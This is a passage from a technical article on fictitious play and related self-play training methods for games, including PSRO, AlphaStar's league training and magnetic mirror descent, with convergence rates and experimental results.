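The slow convergence might still have been due only to adversarial tie-breaking. In 2021, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed that fictitious play on the same game converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) if each player always breaks ties by a fixed order of priority among its strategies. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations, which used random tie-breaking on their game and on games with random payoffs, also suggested a rate of t^(−1/2).

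*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) then presented a game with ten strategies in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and both players use the tenth only once, to set the starting totals. While both players use strategies from one copy, the totals in the second copy rise and those in the third fall. Eventually the second copy's totals overtake the first's and play moves there, then to the third copy and back to the first.

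Each stay in a copy behaves like a new run of rock-paper-scissors, in which the largest total rises quickly at first. That rise would normally slow, but interactions between the copies keep undoing the slowdown. After k stays, the largest total is of order k² and the number of rounds t is of order k³, so their ratio is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

### Games that are slower still

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, show that convergence can be even slower than t^(−1/3). For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the rate is t^(−1/k), again with no ties after a prescribed opening. The rate is t^(−1/3) with 11 strategies, t^(−1/4) with 20 and t^(−1/8) with 76. At t^(−1/8), halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many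 at t^(−1/2). So no single power of t bounds the convergence of fictitious play in all games.

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors. With the starting totals and tie order that Abernethy and colleagues use, lap number q around the three moves takes 9q + 18 rounds and raises the largest total by 1. Later laps therefore take longer for the same rise, which is why the exploitability falls. To slow the fall, we'd want play to keep going back to earlier, shorter laps without losing the height already gained. The new strategies make this happen:

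1. In phase q of the larger game, the players go through q laps in a row, from lap q to lap 2q − 1. This takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the largest total by q.
2. An added "endpoint" strategy, whose total starts the phase well behind the lead and catches up as the laps go by, becomes the best response for exactly one round when the last of these laps ends.
3. That round brings a group of added "reset" strategies into play. The early ones lower the totals of all the old strategies and the later ones raise them again.
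4. By the end, which also takes on the order of q² rounds, the differences between the rock, paper and scissors totals are what they should be at the start of lap q + 1, but all three totals are higher than before.
5. Phase q + 1 begins from there.

So phase 10 plays laps 10 to 19, and phase 11 plays laps 11 to 21, repeating laps 11 to 19. After q phases, the largest total is of order q² and the number of rounds is of order q³, which gives a rate of t^(−1/3). Replacing rock-paper-scissors with this enlarged game in the same construction, and adding new endpoint and reset strategies around it, gives t^(−1/4). Each further repetition slows the rate again, to t^(−1/5), then t^(−1/6), and so on.

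It is hard to choose one fixed payoff table that makes all this happen automatically in every phase, because the payoffs that restore the old totals also determine when the reset strategies become attractive. Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction partly with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and verified the main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

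These games are carefully engineered, so they aren't evidence that chess or poker would converge this slowly. Proofs of the t^(−1/2) rate exist only for a few families of games. One is matching games like Daskalakis and Pan's, with a fixed priority for ties and possibly a different prize for each number. Another is Lazarsfeld and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors rings, which have this rate under any tie-breaking rule if both players start alike. Nobody knows in general which games have the fast rate. It's also open whether fixed tie-breaking can be as bad as Daskalakis and Pan's perverse tie-breaking, where the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of strategies and not just to its square root.

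### Faster variants

Anticipatory fictitious play, from Cloud and colleagues, computes two best responses per round. A player first works out what the opponent would do next under ordinary fictitious play, adds that move to the opponent's average, and then best-responds to the result. This reduces overshoot because the player reacts to the opponent's next move before it happens. In rock-paper-scissors the largest total never exceeds 2, so exploitability is at most 2/t under any tie-breaking rule. The proof covers rings of three or four moves. For games in general, Cloud and colleagues prove only the same worst-case bound as for ordinary fictitious play, but in their numerical comparisons the anticipatory version eventually did better on almost every game.

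Optimistic fictitious play gets a similar effect from one best response per round. It counts the opponent's latest move twice when choosing the next one:

next move = best response to (all past moves + the latest move once more)

In the rock-paper-scissors example, with the players still repeating their move on ties, this makes them switch exactly when the next move draws level, so the slow run becomes the 1/t run. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1/t rate for games where each player has two strategies and the only equilibrium uses both. It has no proof for larger games, but in its experiments with 15 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the largest totals stayed bounded, as they would at a rate of 1/t.

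The same paper also tests letting the players take turns. Robinson noticed in 1951 that this seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. In matching pennies, however, it converges no faster than order t^(−1/2) from nearly every starting point.

In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead change the weight on the new strategy. Ordinary fictitious play gives it a weight of 1/(t + 1). Their method uses whichever weight between a small minimum δ and 1 leaves the smallest gap. Without the minimum, the process can get stuck. If both players are playing rock, the best response is paper and the best weight is 2/3, which gives a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are now tied as best responses. If the players pick paper again, adding any weight to it widens the gap, so the best weight is zero and the process stops with an exploitability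 of 1/3. The minimum forces a small step, which breaks the tie. They prove a convergence rate of 1/t, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game and can be large. Their method suits games small enough to write out as a table, because measuring the gap also requires computing best responses.

### What fictitious play costs

Fictitious play can be much slower than naive self-play in a game whose strategies have a clear order of strength. Cloud and colleagues study a game in which each strategy beats only the one just below it and ties with all the others. With ten strategies, the second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 0.9, and so on down to 0.2 for the tenth over the ninth. Naive self-play moves up one strategy at a time and reaches the top in nine steps. Fictitious play repeats each strategy until the next one scores best against the whole history of play. If it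 keeps its current strategy on ties, it plays the second strategy twice, the third three times and the ninth twenty times, and first plays the tenth in round 65. It is slow because it gives every past opponent equal weight, which protects it from cycles but also keeps it preparing for weak strategies that good players would no longer use.

Fictitious play may also need a number of rounds exponential in the size of the game's description before either player makes a move that belongs to an equilibrium, according to a 2010 result cited by Daskalakis and Pan. Exploitability may still fall during those rounds.

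Fictitious play does not always converge outside zero-sum games. It does in some classes, such as games in which both players have identical interests, but not in Shapley's 1964 game, described earlier. In that game each run is longer than the last by a constant factor, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the increase is a constant number of moves. Every run in Shapley's game is therefore a sizeable share of the history, however long the history is, and the average keeps swinging by the same amount.

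The main practical difficulty is that each player must compute a full best response in every round. In a small game, this only means finding the strategy with the largest total payoff against the opponent's past moves. In Go or StarCraft, it would mean training a new agent until no other agent could beat the current average by more. Even rock-paper-scissors, with only three strategies, takes about 70 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.1 when ties are broken in a way that slows convergence. Versions for large games therefore use reinforcement learning to approximate the best response, and usually train a second network to imitate the average policy so that they don't have to store every past policy.

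The theorem doesn't automatically cover such approximations. Cloud and colleagues' version of Robinson's proof allows some error, since each move need only be the best against slightly altered totals. But the alteration must stay below a fixed size while the totals can grow with the number of rounds, so the error in the average payoffs must shrink like 1/t. A learned best response whose error stays about the same from round to round doesn't meet that condition.

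## How do large training runs use past and specialised opponents?

Large training runs approximate both parts of fictitious play. They train a best response with reinforcement learning and represent the average strategy with a second network or a pool of saved policies.

### A best-response network and an average network

In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver adapted fictitious play to games with many moves and called the result fictitious self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, we can average two strategies by averaging their probabilities. Averaging is harder in a longer game because we also have to account for how often each strategy reaches a given situation.

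Suppose half of a poker player's past strategies always raise in the first round and always bluff in the last. The other half raise one time in ten and never bluff. How often does the average strategy bluff after it has raised? Averaging the two bluffing rates gives 50%. But the aggressive strategies reach this situation ten times as often, so the correct answer is

(0.5 × 1 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

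Sampling applies these weights automatically. If we repeatedly pick a past strategy at random, have it play a whole game and record its moves, more of the records for that situation come from the aggressive strategies. A network trained to predict the recorded moves then approximates the average strategy.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built this into a system called neural fictitious self-play. Each player has two networks. The best-response network estimates the value of each move and picks the highest, and the average network imitates the moves that the best-response network has made over the whole run. Training repeats four steps:

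1. Before each game, each player uses its best-response network with probability η (0.1 in the experiments) and its average network otherwise.
2. The players play the game and store every move and reward in a first memory, which keeps only recent experience.
3. A player that used its best-response network also stores its moves in a second memory. Reservoir sampling keeps this memory representative of the whole run.
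4. The best-response network trains on the first memory and the average network on the second.

If both players always used their average networks, each would face an ideal opponent for learning a best response, but the average networks would have no best-response games to imitate. The 10% share of best-response play provides those games. It also makes each player train against the opponent's average strategy with a little extra weight on the opponent's latest strategy, much as in optimistic fictitious play.

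In Leduc poker, the average policy reached an exploitability of 0.06, and larger networks did better. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the second memory with a sliding window of recent games, training diverged. With η at 0.5, progress stalled.

Heinrich and Silver also tested ordinary deep Q-learning, in which each player uses only a best-response network. Its final policy was highly exploitable, as we would expect from a deterministic poker player. They then trained a network to imitate the average of the Q-learning players' past play but, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, that average didn't approach equilibrium. They argue that the Q-learning players generated narrow, highly correlated experience, whereas an average policy changes slowly and gives the networks more stable data.

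Heinrich and Silver tested how the method performs with imperfect best responses by adding random errors to them in an exact, table-based version. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried.

In limit Texas hold'em, the agent played the top three programs from a 2014 computer poker competition and lost to all three, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. This is a good result for a system with no built-in poker knowledge, but head-to-head play doesn't measure how exploitable the agent was.

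### Mixing in saved versions

A pool of saved policies can replace the average network. OpenAI used a simple form of this for OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2. The current policy played itself in 80% of games and a past version in the other 20%. OpenAI gave each past version a quality score and lowered it whenever the current policy beat that version, so the games against past versions gradually shifted towards those that could still win. OpenAI Five later beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents, though under simplified rules and with a restricted set of characters.

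This mixture is far from the one in fictitious play, and it wouldn't stop cycling in rock-paper-scissors. If the current policy always plays rock, then against 80% rock and 20% past play, paper earns at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the past play was. Rock earns at most 0.2 and scissors loses, so the best response is paper. By the same argument, the next best response is scissors, then rock again. A 20% share of old opponents helps when one policy can play well against both old and new ones, as in the two-weight network, where even a small share of old games prevented forgetting.

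### Building a payoff table

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, whether it is strong, weak or redundant. The double oracle algorithm instead keeps a small set of strategies for each player and weights them by finding an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It then adds each player's best response to that equilibrium, chosen from the full game, and repeats. It stops when neither player's best response earns more than that player already gets at the equilibrium, because the equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

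Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to games that are too large for exact best responses. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Start with one policy per player, which moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
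3. Use the table to choose a mixture of the stored policies for each player.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

The choice of mixture in step 3 determines which algorithm we get:

| Opponents for the new policy | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| The policy that is still training | Ordinary self-play |
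| The most recent stored policy | Best-response self-play |
| All stored policies equally | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

In the four-move game from earlier, B beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 0.5. If double oracle starts with only rock in its population, it first adds paper, the best response. The equilibrium of rock and paper is always to play paper, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is the uniform mixture, against which B earns 0.5 and everything else earns 0. The algorithm then adds B and stops, because nothing beats B.

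Double oracle also avoids fictitious play's slow progress. In Cloud and colleagues' game of ten strategies, each of which beats only the one just below it, fictitious play first used the top strategy in round 65. Double oracle reaches it with nine best responses, as naive self-play does, because the equilibrium of the strategies found so far always gives some weight to the newest one, which only the next strategy up can beat. Double oracle may have to add every strategy in a game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

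Lanctot and colleagues note that a policy trained only against an equilibrium never meets the opponents that the equilibrium leaves out, so it may play badly against them. They therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability of being chosen as the opponent. With an exploration rate γ of 0.1 and ten policies, each policy gets at least 1% of the games.

PSRO needs a lot of computation for two main reasons. First, a two-player table with K policies per side has K² cells, and adding a policy to each side creates 2K + 1 more. At 1,000 games per cell, a table of 100 by 100 policies takes ten million games. Second, each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues' faster variant fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of those at its own level and below. It doesn't need the full table,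 but it only approximates PSRO. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of games PSRO needs, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

### Training only against opponents a policy can beat

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant called rectified PSRO. For each policy in the equilibrium, it trains a new policy only against the equilibrium members that the original policy already beats or ties. This builds on each policy's strengths instead of correcting its weaknesses. The aim is a population of specialists that together cover more of the game.

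The disc game shows the reasoning. Suppose three strategies are spaced evenly around the centre. Their equilibrium mixture averages out to the centre, which ties with everything, so training against it gives a policy no direction to improve in. If each strategy instead trains only against itself and the one it beats, all three spread out and cover more of the disc. For a strategy at angle 0, the one it beats is at −120 degrees. Training against that opponent pushes it mostly outwards, training against itself pushes it sideways, and the combined push is outwards at 30 degrees. Spreading out gains nothing in the disc game, because the mixture was already unexploitable, but in a larger game the wider population might contain something new.

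Balduzzi and colleagues found that the rectified version consistently did better than the alternatives in their two allocation games. It can still fail in simple cases. If B's margin in the four-move game is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the population already contains rock, paper and scissors, the population stops growing even though B beats its equilibrium by 0.4. Rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors, where rock earns 0.5 and B earns only 0.4, so rock's best response is to stay as it is. The same holds for paper and scissors. Training on strengths helps a population spread out, but it can miss an all-round improvement such as B, which ordinary double oracle would add at this point.

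### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, combines several of these ideas in a method that Vinyals and colleagues call league training. The league is a growing pool of frozen policies, called players, and the agents in training regularly add copies of themselves to it. StarCraft has three races with different units, so the league had 12 agents in training: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters per race.

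All the agents began by imitating humans. DeepMind trained a network for each race on 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. These networks were already better than about 84% of ranked human players before any reinforcement learning.

League training then chose opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. Instead of sampling past players equally, it samples opponent B for agent A with probability

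f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C and f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat A most often, and more strongly for larger p. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own level. Here is how four opponents would share the games if p were 2:

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal sampling | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
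|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 70% | 25% | 6% | 41% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 46% |
| 2% | 25% | 68% | 4% |

Equal sampling uses a quarter of the games on an opponent that A nearly always beats. It also gives A little incentive to fix a rare weakness, because losing every game to one opponent in a pool of 100 lowers A's average win rate by at most one percentage point. The default weighting makes A face that opponent most often. However, A may then lose nearly every game and learn little, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use the alternative weighting.

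The three types of agent differ in whom they play, when they add a copy to the league, and whether they reset to the imitation network:

- **Main agents** are the ones that DeepMind meant to deploy. They play the current main agents in 35% of games and prioritised past players in 50%. The other 15% go to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat, or to self-play if there are none. A main agent adds a copy of itself every 2 billion steps and never resets.
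- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. If a main exploiter wins less than 20% of its games, it spends half of them on earlier, easier versions. It joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, and then resets.
- **League exploiters** play the whole league to find strategies that no player in it can beat. They join after beating every player in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps, and then reset with a probability of 25%.

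The exploiters don't need to be good all-round players, and a main agent might easily beat one after some practice. Resetting them lets each new one look for a different weakness. Once an exploiter joins the league, its strategy stays there as a training opponent.

The league also uses imitation to preserve old skills. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use air units badly at first and lose, so reinforcement learning soon discourages it from trying them. DeepMind therefore penalised every agent throughout training for departing from the imitation network's move probabilities. It also gave main agents extra rewards in some games for following a build order (the sequence in which a player makes its first buildings and units) from a randomly chosen human game.

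After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players. DeepMind tested the three final main agents anonymously on the official online ladder, where they ranked above 99.8% of human players. Each agent was a single network, not a mixture over the league, so fictitious play's guarantee for the average policy wouldn't apply to them even if training had involved no approximations.

DeepMind's argument that this was safe relies on results from the league. The equilibrium of the whole league gave most of its weight to recent players, which suggests that later agents were better than earlier ones and had not cycled. DeepMind also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues report around 3 million cycles that include an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents made up under a third of the league,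 so we should expect fewer cycles among them. But groups of three that include an exploiter were only about 40 times as numerous as groups of three main agents, and they formed about 15,000 times as many cycles.

### What each part of the league contributed

DeepMind tested the parts in a smaller setting, with one race, one map and 10 billion training steps. The first comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column is the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

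| Training opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play improved much faster than either method that used only past versions, but it typically lost to at least one of its predecessors. Adding prioritised past opponents fixed this without lowering the rating.

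The second comparison added exploiters. It measured the main agents' ratings and relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues play each other at equilibrium, each using its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

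The exploiters improved both the main agents and the league. The ratings may slightly overstate their benefit, because the test opponents included early exploiters from the full training run, and agents trained with exploiters were better prepared for them. Relative population performance also measures a league that can choose among all its players, an option the single agent on the ladder did not have.

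Human data mattered more than any of these choices. Without it, the rating was 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and starting reinforcement learning from the imitation network raised that to 1,020. Adding a penalty for drifting away from that network raised the rating to 1,400, and adding build orders from human games raised it to 1,540. The league found weaknesses within a range of play that humans had already largely explored.

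### Weaknesses that the league missed

DeepMind noted that the ladder games didn't measure how AlphaStar would hold up against an opponent who could play it repeatedly, but the published games contain some clear failures. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with armed towers built beside the enemy base. They also say AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often didn't know what its opponent was doing. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, found a game in which a human hid a worker in an unseen part of the map, and AlphaStar ignored it and lost to an early attack.

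DeepMind had tested its main agents against the Cannon Rush. To check robustness, it trained 17 opponents that each followed a particular human strategy, including a cannon rush. The main agents got better against this set as training went on, but beating a network that follows a cannon rush build order presumably doesn't guarantee beating a skilled human who uses the same idea. Coverage depends on how well the training opponents play a strategy as well as on whether they play it at all.

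Researchers also disagree about why the main exploiters' results got worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt the system and trained it for ten days, saw the same decline but suggest that late in training it became too hard for an exploiter to find a winning strategy by exploring freely. Both explanations could be true, but the Cannon Rush losses show that at least some weaknesses remained.

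### Leagues with less computing power

According to Han and colleagues, AlphaStar trained on 3,072 cores of Google's specialised chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores, and OpenAI Five on 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 processor cores. Few other groups can afford this much hardware, and a smaller league seems to work less well.

Han and colleagues tried AlphaStar's set-up on 288 graphics processors, with one race (Zerg) and one map. Their agents kept improving against older versions, but within five days almost every player in the league was building the same five types of unit. An earlier run of more than 20 days had a similar result. At their scale, training one exploiter for as long as AlphaStar did would have taken over ten days, and shorter training produced exploiters that couldn't keep up with the main agent.

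Part of the problem may be that Zerg against Zerg rewards less variety than other match-ups. AlphaStar also relied on only four types of unit when it played this match-up on the ladder.

Han and colleagues responded by giving the exploiters better starting points. They trained six extra imitation networks on human games that featured particular units or tactics, and started some exploiters from these. Other exploiters resumed from earlier ones instead of resetting. One type resumed from an old exploiter that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, which kept the main agent's opponents challenging but beatable. The resulting league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent lost only one game in its matches against three strong amateur players.

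They also dropped the league exploiters because they conjectured that the main agent would learn about as much from the same number of games against past versions. AlphaStar's ablation, in which league exploiters added 131 rating points, suggests otherwise.

Strong exploiters can also cause problems. For a while, Han and colleagues' main agent built anti-air defences whenever its opponent walled off its own base, before it had seen any aircraft. The agent had overfitted to a strong exploiter from that period, which walled itself in and then attacked from the air. Early anti-air defences make sense against that exploiter but are wasteful against opponents that build a wall for another reason.

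### Giving exploiters a direction

Huang and colleagues kept AlphaStar's basic league and changed how the exploiters search. Each new kind of exploiter gets one human build order to follow until its next reset, and there are two ways to choose it:

- An exploitative exploiter gets a build order with which the main agent already wins often. It starts as a copy of the main agent and refines that strategy, which tends to reveal weaknesses in detailed unit control.
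- An explorative exploiter gets a build order that the main agent currently follows badly. It starts from the imitation network and earns a reward for each correct step up to its first mistake. It tends to reveal whole strategies that the main agent isn't prepared for.

They also trained the agents to predict the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and rewarded scouting that improved these predictions. Adding prediction and scouting to the AlphaStar set-up raised the win rate against each of four opponents that specialised in a single strategy. The largest gain was from 22% to 52%.

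To compare their new system, ROA-Star, with their rebuilt AlphaStar, Huang and colleagues trained both for ten days on equal hardware. Each main agent then played 100 games against every player in both leagues.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The gap in the worst win rate is far larger than the gap in the average win rate, so most of the improvement is in robustness. But the opponents came only from these two leagues, and the baseline isn't DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had much more computing power and trained for 44 days.

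Huang and colleagues then trained ROA-Star for 50 days and invited three top professionals to play 20 games each against it, encouraging them to try different strategies and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games against the three players, on one map and with both sides playing the Protoss race. This is a harder test of exploitability than anonymous ladder games, because the humans could learn from one game to the next. ROA-Star led all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they got to know it. Within 20 games, none of them found a strategy that beat it every time, and we don't know whether the decline would have continued.

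## Can a single policy learn to be hard to exploit without a stored population?

Fictitious play, PSRO and AlphaStar's league all keep a record of past policies, either as saved copies or as a network that imitates their average. Regularised self-play keeps no such record. The policy trains against its current self, but each update also pulls it towards a reference policy, often the one that plays every move with equal probability. If this works, the last policy is close to equilibrium and we can deploy it directly.

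### How a pull turns a circle into a spiral

Under the replicator dynamic, a rock-paper-scissors policy circles the equilibrium for ever and the product r × p × s stays constant. Now charge each move a penalty of α times the logarithm of its probability divided by its probability under the reference. With a uniform reference, this makes overused moves cost something and gives underused moves a small bonus. The logarithm of the product then changes at the rate

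3α × [(r − 1/3) log r + (p − 1/3) log p + (s − 1/3) log s]

This is positive everywhere except at the uniform mixture, because moves with more than a third of the probability also have larger logarithms. The product therefore keeps rising until the policy reaches the equilibrium, and the closed loop becomes an inward spiral. Rating differences had the same effect in the disc game with a penalty for distance from the centre.

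Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, turn this idea into a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent. The "magnet" is the reference policy, ρ. At each update, the new policy is the π that maximises

average of q(A) under π − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, current policy)

- The first term is the policy's value, where q(A) is what move A earns on average against the current opponent. On its own, this term would give a best response.
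- The second penalises distance from the magnet, measured by KL divergence. The temperature α sets the strength of the pull.
- The third penalises distance from the current policy, which keeps each update small. A larger step size η allows bigger changes.

The solution is a short formula. The new probability of each move is proportional to

[current probability × ρ^(αη) × e^(ηq)]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0 this update is Hedge, which spirals outwards. The table compares the two updates in rock-paper-scissors, starting from the rock-heavy policy used earlier, with η = 1 and a uniform magnet.

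| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors with α = 0 | Exploitability | Rock, paper, scissors with α = 0.5 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 32%, 53%, 15% | 0.21 | 33%, 40%, 27% | 0.06 |
| 6 | 9%, 51%, 40% | 0.42 | 30%, 35%, 35% | 0.05 |
| 9 | 14%, 10%, 76% | 0.65 | 33%, 32%, 35% | 0.03 |
| 12 | 66%, 3%, 31% | 0.35 | 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.01 |

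### The bias, and two ways to remove it

The uniform magnet works better in rock-paper-scissors than in most games because uniform play happens to be the equilibrium there. In other games it pulls the policy away from the equilibrium. In the four-move game from earlier, where B beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 0.5, the only equilibrium is to always play B. With a uniform magnet, the policy settles where B is e^(0.5/α) times as likely as each other move. At α = 0.5 it plays B only 48% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.26. The exploitability falls to 0.10 at α = 0.2 and 0.01 at α = 0.1.

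Researchers call such a resting point a regularised equilibrium, or a quantal response equilibrium when the magnet is uniform. Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent converges to it exponentially fast if the step size is small enough. For a game written out as a table with payoffs between −1 and 1, the step size can be as large as α, and each update then shrinks a bound on the distance by a factor of 1 + α². So halving the bound takes about 70 updates at α = 0.1 and about 7,000 at α = 0.01. (The run in the table breaks this condition and converges anyway. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

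Starting with a strong pull and gradually weakening it can remove the bias, but this is slow, for the reason just given, and risky when the learner estimates payoffs from sampled games. Noise can overwhelm a weak pull and bring back the cycling, according to *Nash Policy Gradient* (2025).

The alternative is to keep the pull strong and move the magnet. In the four-move game with α = 0.5, we can solve for the regularised equilibrium, make it the new magnet, and solve again. Each round multiplies the odds of B over each other move by e. The fifth solution has an exploitability of 0.01, the same as a single solution at α = 0.1. *Nash Policy Gradient* uses this method. Sokota and colleagues tested both methods in small games, weakening the pull in one case and letting the magnet trail continuously behind the policy in the other. The last policy approached equilibrium in both.

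### Stratego and the gap in the theory

The moving reference came from earlier work by Julien Pérolat and colleagues at DeepMind. In 2021 they published a regularised learning rule and proved that it converges in continuous time, even in games with hidden information. The rule was slow in practice. According to Sokota and colleagues, it took 200,000 iterations to reach an exploitability of about 0.08 in Leduc poker, while magnetic mirror descent took under 1,000.

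Its successor, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), adds the penalty to the rewards, trains until the policy roughly settles, makes the result the new reference and repeats. DeepMind used it in 2022 for DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. According to *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), DeepNash blends gradually from one reference to the next, which requires a complicated training procedure with several phases.

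In 2025, Sokota and another group of colleagues reached superhuman strength in Stratego with self-play and search during play. They reduced the pull and the learning rate on a schedule of the form (1 + Cx)^(−k), where x is the fraction of training completed and C and k are constants. This schedule falls quickly at first and then levels off, so some pull remains late in training.

The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent doesn't cover the version used with neural networks. It assumes exact payoffs, and in games with many moves it also assumes that the learner updates its plan for the whole game at once, whereas a neural network updates its move probabilities separately in each situation. Sokota and colleagues found that this local version converged in all four of the small games they tried, but they had no guarantee for it. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar gave a partial guarantee in 2024,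 proving that a policy-gradient method has best-iterate convergence to a regularised equilibrium in games with hidden information.

Best-iterate convergence means that, as training goes on, the best policy so far gets arbitrarily close to the target, though the last policy could still be worse. To use the best policy, we'd have to save checkpoints and work out which one it is, which is difficult in a large game because exploitability is hard to measure.

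### Why an ordinary algorithm might be enough

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers had mostly treated as a weak baseline for games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that it shares three features with magnetic mirror descent. It raises the expected reward, it limits each update by ignoring gains from moving the policy too far at once, and it usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many moves. The KL divergence from a policy to the uniform one equals log n (for n moves) minus the policy's entropy, so an entropy bonus at each decision pulls the policy towards a uniform magnet.

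If so, PPO's poor record may have come from its settings. In Sokota and colleagues' comparison, PPO didn't reliably become less exploitable with training, but they ran it with a software library's default settings, which include an entropy bonus of zero. Rudolph and colleagues list the default entropy bonuses in seven popular libraries, and none is above 0.01. In their experiments, values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results.

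### Seven thousand runs

Testing this properly needed games that are large enough to be interesting but small enough for exact exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast code for five:

- Liar's Dice, in which each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret and the players then make rising claims about all four.
- Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, both on 3×3 boards, in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another.
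- "Abrupt" versions of these two, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

They compared seven algorithms. Three were policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and its variant PPG. The others were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and ESCHER, which adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to neural networks. CFR is the standard way to solve poker-like games exactly. It minimises regret separately at every information state, and its average policy approaches equilibrium.

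Rudolph and colleagues tested each algorithm with 50 random settings per game and ran each setting three times, for 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the best five settings for each combination of algorithm and game with ten new random seeds, another 1,750 runs, so that lucky runs during tuning couldn't inflate the final results. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

None of the four other algorithms beat the policy-gradient methods in any game. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play sometimes came close or matched them, PSRO mostly did badly, and ESCHER was never competitive. The three policy-gradient methods were about equally good.

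Matches between the trained policies gave similar results. On a scale where 1 means winning every game, the policy-gradient methods beat neural fictitious self-play by 0.08 to 0.30, ESCHER by 0.18 to 0.52 and PSRO by 0.27 to 0.49. The margins between the policy-gradient methods were never above 0.03.

The main exploitability results are plots, but some numbers are available. The table gives PSRO's results across its 50 settings and, for comparison, those of two methods that store the whole game as a table and use no neural network.

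| Game | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median | Exact fictitious play, 512 rounds | Discounted CFR, 512 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.102 | below 0.001 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.287 | below 0.001 |

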